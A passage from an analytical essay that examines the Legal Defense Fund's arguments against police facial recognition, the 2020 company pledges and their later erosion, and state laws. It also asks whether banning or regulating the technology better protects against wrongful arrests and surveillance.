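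A list of serious violent crimes would address LDF's complaint about the breadth of the criminal code. Elsewhere in the same testimony, LDF suggested limiting another exception to credible threats of serious or fatal violence. LDF's best reply would be Ingram's case, in which police treated a shout through a megaphone as a felony assault. A list would therefore restrain police only if someone checked the accusation before the search, which a judge could do if a warrant were required. Combining the list with a warrant requirement seems a better compromise than applying the same rule to arson and loitering.

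### Searches that people never hear about

People can be in a police gallery without ever being arrested. A friend's social media post may be enough to put someone in Clearview AI's gallery. At least 31 states let police search driver's license photos or request such searches, according to the 2021 joint statement, and 21 gave the FBI access. LDF objects that many of those drivers do not know their photos can be searched.

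The objection to searching driver's licenses is in tension with the over-policing argument. A gallery of license photos resembles the general population much more closely than a gallery of mugshots, so switching to licenses would reduce the racial skew in who can come up as a candidate. It would also put millions more people in what critics call a perpetual lineup. LDF can oppose the use of both, but a legislature that permits searches has to decide which galleries police may use.

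Police usually reply to these worries that a match is only a lead. The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, forbids arrests based solely on a match, or solely on a match and a lineup identification. This rule is a safeguard against arresting the wrong person, but it doesn't stop police from seeking accurate leads they shouldn't have, such as the name of someone at a peaceful march.

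It can also make secrecy worse. If prosecutors present only the evidence that police gathered after the match, the defendant may never learn that software matched him, and so cannot ask for the details that the joint statement said defendants need. Courts can enforce disclosure when the facts come out. In one New York case, the judge found that investigators had used unauthorized facial recognition and improperly obtained driver's license data. The court dismissed the case because prosecutors had not met their disclosure duties in time, according to internetcases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case*.

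### Face scans on the street

Since 2025, federal immigration agents have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan the faces of people they meet and search government databases. Detectives usually start with a crime and look for a person, but the app lets agents scan anyone on the sidewalk without first having a crime to investigate.

Immigration agents used a facial recognition app in Minnesota in early 2026 during Operation Metro Surge, a large enforcement campaign. In *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) wrote that agents racially profiled residents and targeted people who were protesting or observing arrests. They argued that the app exposes Black migrants to more surveillance and more errors, and that agents also scan citizens because they do not know anyone's immigration status beforehand. Their article is advocacy and does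 not give the number of protesters scanned.

This argument is close to LDF's, but LDF did not write it. LDF's 2021 letter and 2024 testimony both predate the app. The letter did object to earlier searches by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) of millions of driver's license photos without the drivers' knowledge.

ICE now plans to offer a similar app to local police, potentially in more than a thousand agencies. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech To Thousands* (2026) describes the plan, which the news site 404 Media found in an internal government document. An officer would scan a face, and the app would search more than 250 million records. It would show either an instruction not to detain the person for ICE or a code for getting more information from the agency. The document acknowledges that officers will also scan US citizens.

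## What has LDF asked of companies and lawmakers?

In its two fullest statements on facial recognition, LDF makes demands of lawmakers but not of companies, which it cites mainly as evidence. In its 2021 letter to Congress, LDF listed Amazon, Microsoft and IBM alongside cities and states that had restricted police use, and concluded that the federal government "should follow suit."

### What three companies promised in June 2020

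All three companies acted within four days, during the protests over George Floyd's murder. IBM acted first and went furthest. Meyer (2020) reported in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* that the company told Congress it no longer offered general purpose facial recognition or analysis software. IBM still planned to support existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

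Amazon stopped police from using its Rekognition software for only a year. The company said in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped the pause would give Congress time to pass rules. Groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using the software.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights," according to *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition* (Vanian, 2020). Microsoft gave up little, since Smith also said it had not been selling the technology to police (Michigan Public, 2020).

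Critics welcomed the announcements but doubted the companies' motives. Consumer Reports' *Big Tech Backs Away From Supplying Facial Recognition to Police* quotes Evan Greer of the advocacy group Fight for the Future, who said that Amazon and Microsoft wanted regulation so that their own lawyers could help write it. Greer had some reason for suspicion, because a Microsoft employee who was also a state senator had written Washington State's new facial recognition law. Joy Buolamwini, the lead researcher on *Gender Shades*, said the public could not rely on companies to regulate themselves and called for a federal moratorium on all government use.

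The pledges also left police with plenty of other suppliers. Clearview AI and NEC, which both sold to governments, would not comment on their plans.

### Where the companies stand now

Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021. The ACLU (2021) responded that the threats from police use were "identical" to those of a year earlier. Amazon updated the service terms of AWS, its cloud computing business, in May 2026, and they still include the pause. But the pause covers only "police departments" that use face comparison in criminal investigations, and it exempts searches for missing persons.

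It is unclear whether the FBI counts as a police department under Amazon's pause. In January 2024, the news site FedScoop found that the Justice Department had listed an FBI project using Rekognition to find items such as weapons and nudity in images. The listing did not mention face matching, and Amazon said that nothing in it showed a violation. *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that when Computer Weekly asked whether the pause applied to federal agencies, Amazon repeated that it covered police departments. Computer Weekly also checked archived copies of Amazon's terms and found that the words about criminal investigations first appeared on June 26, 2020, about two weeks after Amazon announced the pause.

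The AWS terms add to the doubt because they set rules, including staff training and a public disclosure, for any "law enforcement agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations. Amazon would hardly need those rules if it had barred every such agency. Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* reports that a former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold Rekognition to UK police, and that the company denies it.

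Microsoft has kept its promise more clearly. As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its face software prohibits use by or for state and local police in the United States. It also prohibits police anywhere from using the software on body or dashboard cameras to identify people in real time. The company had earlier turned down a California police department that wanted to do this, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*. Microsoft does allow governments to identify missing people and crime victims, respond to life-threatening emergencies, and help prosecute or defend a suspect already in custody.

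IBM's record is the hardest to reconcile with its 2020 letter. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics system for the British Home Office, Wilding reported in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. The system starts with fingerprints and later adds one-to-many face matching for immigration officers and police. IBM replied that the system was not general purpose facial recognition and could not be used to identify people in a crowd because it could not process video.

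That difference is real, but police ordinarily use facial recognition to search a database. IBM had said in September 2020 that one-to-many matching was the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling. The contract lasts five years, according to ERP Today's *IBM changes face with $70m UK Gov recognition software deal*, so it should run until 2028.

### Do the companies' decisions support a ban?

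LDF's letter exaggerated when it stated that the three companies had "stopped selling facial recognition technology to law enforcement agencies" because of its dangers. Microsoft had no police sales to stop, and Amazon had made no promise about federal agencies. Amazon's short announcement did not name any danger, although IBM's letter did.

Amazon and Microsoft were waiting for a law regulating how police use facial recognition, while LDF wants a law banning police from using it. If Congress had passed the rules Amazon and Microsoft wanted, the companies could have resumed sales to police.

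The companies' decisions are evidence that voluntary limits are fragile. A company can end a pause, define it narrowly or take a new contract abroad, and the public cannot enforce the original promise. LDF hinted at this in a footnote citing a report that Congress had passed no law on police use of facial recognition in the year after the pledges.

### What LDF asked of Congress

LDF asked the House subcommittee not to authorize police use of facial recognition, and to deal with police accountability, brutality and over-policing first. It wrote that any attempt to address the technology "must confront and first end racially disparate policing practices."

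Taken literally, this is a moratorium rather than a ban, but LDF did not explain how to determine that racially disparate policing had ended, or who would decide. Arrest rates can differ between groups for reasons other than police bias, so a legislature would need to choose a measure and a threshold. Without them, LDF's condition works as a permanent ban. Microsoft's condition was also vague, but people could tell whether Congress had passed a law.

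The letter also does not specify how Congress should stop local police from using facial recognition. Congress can forbid federal agencies to use it. With state and local departments, Congress usually attaches conditions to federal grants, and a department willing to give up the money could keep using the technology.

LDF still had good reasons to want federal action. It pointed out that no federal guidelines specify what other evidence police need before they arrest someone the software has matched. It also cited reporting that police in cities with bans could still get facial recognition results from other agencies. City councils have little control over searches run by state or federal analysts.

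The George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, the main police reform bill of the time, would have done far less than LDF wanted. BloombergQuint's *Amazon to Pause Use of Facial Recognition Software by Police* reported that the bill, as introduced in June 2020, would have blocked real-time facial recognition on footage from federal officers' body cameras. Consumer Reports instead described the provision as a ban on scanning body camera footage without a warrant. Under either description, police could still have run a facial recognition search on a still from a shop's camera, as they did in the case of Robert Williams.

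LDF did not mention the bill in its letter, so the letter does not show whether LDF supported the body camera limit or thought it was too weak. The House passed the bill in 2020 and again in 2021, but the Senate never did.

### What LDF asked of Maryland

In 2024, LDF testified against Senate Bill 182 and House Bill 338, which would have allowed police to use facial recognition only for listed purposes. It said it preferred a prohibition, but called the bills' aim "a step in the right direction."

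These positions are compatible. LDF thought that the bills' general approach was better than having no rules, but that their exceptions were wide enough to defeat it. It objected to three in particular, besides the one for protesters:

- Police could investigate any crime that posed "a substantial and ongoing threat to public safety or national security." LDF feared that they would call a threat "ongoing" merely because they had not caught the suspect. It wanted "substantial" to mean a credible threat of serious or fatal violence to more than one person.
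- Police could not identify people out of personal interest, unless this was related to the agency's "legitimate duties or objectives." The bill did not define those.
- Police could use the technology for "otherwise legitimate activity unrelated to a criminal investigation." LDF argued that this made the bill's list of permitted purposes pointless.

The third objection is especially strong. A list of serious crimes restricts only criminal investigations, so it does nothing if an officer can run the same search under another name. LDF's definition of a substantial threat is narrow by comparison, though it would apply only to this catch-all category, not to the specific crimes listed.

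LDF also wanted police to publish much more information. It asked for annual reports to include the number of false positives and false negatives, complaints of bias, policy violations, and the age, race and sex connected with each search, and for the audit materials to be available to anyone through a public records request.

Such reports would supply much of the data missing from the debate about wrongful arrests, but false positives would be hard to count. If the software returns 50 candidates, at least 49 are the wrong person, but police may investigate only one. A department could report 49 errors, one error or none from the same search, depending on how it defines an error. If a suspect pleads guilty, police may also never learn that the match was wrong. The law would therefore need to define an error and require departments to record what happened to each candidate they pursued.

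LDF's last demand was that the state's Motor Vehicle Administration clearly notify people in writing, when they get a driver's license or identification card, that police may search their photos. The searches would continue, but people would know about them. LDF did not ask for a right to opt out, and most people who need to drive could not realistically refuse the license.

### The trouble with 98 percent

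LDF's most specific demand was a minimum accuracy score. Before police could use a system, NIST would have to test it, and the system would need a true positive rate of at least 98 percent in every demographic group. LDF justified this threshold by citing the "dire" risks of false positives, including wrongful arrest.

But a true positive rate does not measure false positives. Suppose that NIST tests a system with 2,000 searches for each of two groups:

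| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for someone in the gallery | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Searches that find the right person | 980 | 980 |
| **True positive rate** | **98%** | **98%** |
| Searches for someone not in the gallery | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Searches that return a stranger | 5 | 50 |
| **False positive rate** | **0.5%** | **5%** |

The system passes LDF's test with identical scores, although people in Group B face ten times as many false matches. LDF warned about this kind of gap when it quoted NIST's "ten to one hundred times" range.

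The standard could even make false matches more common. With a stricter threshold, the system might have found 97 percent of the people in Group B, returned a stranger in 3 percent of the other searches, and failed. The vendor could then lower the threshold until the system found 98 percent and passed, even if it now returned a stranger in 5 percent of the other searches. Returning a longer list of candidates can also raise the true positive rate, because the list is more likely to include the right person.

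LDF reasoned that more accurate algorithms make fewer errors of every kind and should have smaller gaps between groups. This is partly true as a general tendency, and a 98 percent floor would exclude very poor products. But lawmakers worried about false positives could limit them directly by setting a maximum false positive rate for every group. They could require vendors to meet it at the threshold police will use, with gallery size and photo quality similar to those police use.

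A drawback of such a rule is that, with blurry photos, perhaps no system can find 98 percent of suspects while keeping false matches very rare. Lawmakers would then have to choose between these goals, and LDF's concern about innocent people suggests that they should accept more missed suspects.

Virginia had already written a 98 percent true positive requirement into law in 2022, and the law also required "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups. The second condition is closer to LDF's concern, but "minimal" sets no numerical limit. The standard is also easy to misdescribe. In PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s Facial-Recognition Ban Points to Growing Qualms Over Privacy*, one commentator said that certain states require software "at least 98 percent accurate across all demographics." Many readers would take this to mean that no more than two matches in a hundred are wrong, but a true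 positive rate doesn't measure the share of matches that are wrong.

### What Maryland and other states did

Maryland chose to regulate facial recognition through a law that took effect on October 1, 2024. Police may use the technology only to investigate listed crimes, and a match cannot establish probable cause without other, independently obtained evidence. Prosecutors must tell defendants when the technology was used. LDF did not get its main request, but the disclosure rule addresses its complaint about hidden searches.

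Other places have moved in the same direction since LDF wrote to Congress. Its 2021 letter cited San Francisco's ban, a new one in King County, Washington, and limits on at least some police use in seven states. Virginia, which had just barred local police from using the technology without the legislature's permission, replaced that rule with regulation a year later. New Orleans lifted its ban in the summer of 2022. California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023, and Montana passed a law that year requiring a warrant for most police searches that use the technology.

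Even Maine's 2021 law, which LDF praised as the strongest in any state, lets police ask the state's motor vehicle bureau or the FBI to run a search if police have probable cause to believe that an unidentified person committed a serious crime. The law therefore supports the case for strict regulation at least as well as the case for prohibition.

### Ban or regulate?

The best argument for a ban is that rules rely on the officers they are meant to restrain, who decide whether a case fits the list of crimes, whether the other evidence is independent and what goes into the annual report. LDF cited an early assessment of local surveillance laws that found limited compliance. In New Orleans, police received live alerts from a private network while the city's official reports covered only a few searches. A ban is simpler to enforce because any search is a violation, so an auditor does not need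 to reconstruct the officer's reasons for it.

That advantage shrinks if police can ask someone else to run the search. A serious ban would have to cover requests to other agencies and private groups, and probably keep the results out of court. It would also have to stay in force when crime rises, unlike the ban in New Orleans.

Supporters of regulation can argue that a ban would prevent searches when police have a clear image of a murderer and no other lead, or need to identify a child in an abuse video. In its letter, LDF held up Amazon and Microsoft as examples but did not include the exceptions both companies had made for missing people. A blanket ban is hard to defend when police are searching for a missing child, because such a search carries little of the risk that LDF described.

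In their 2024 report on facial recognition, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended federal rules rather than a general ban, while accepting that some uses might need to be prohibited. In its Maryland testimony, LDF quoted the report's warnings that police can use the technology at a distance and on a large scale, and that heavier surveillance can reinforce itself. Those passages support LDF's view of the dangers, but the National Academies did not think those dangers required LDF's remedy.

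The report also noted that the harm from a false positive varies by application, which is a reason to treat different police uses differently. Continuous tracking of people in public should be banned, because it records everyone's movements and abuse would be hard to detect. A warrant, a limit on false positives and disclosure to the defendant would address most of LDF's objections to a single search in a murder case, while leaving police a useful tool.

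This compromise works only if someone outside the police department enforces it. Judges have to be willing to refuse warrants, auditors need access to the software's search logs, and courts have to exclude evidence when officers break the rules. A legislature that will not provide this enforcement would do better to pass the ban, because it would otherwise be letting police search without anyone checking whether they follow the rules.
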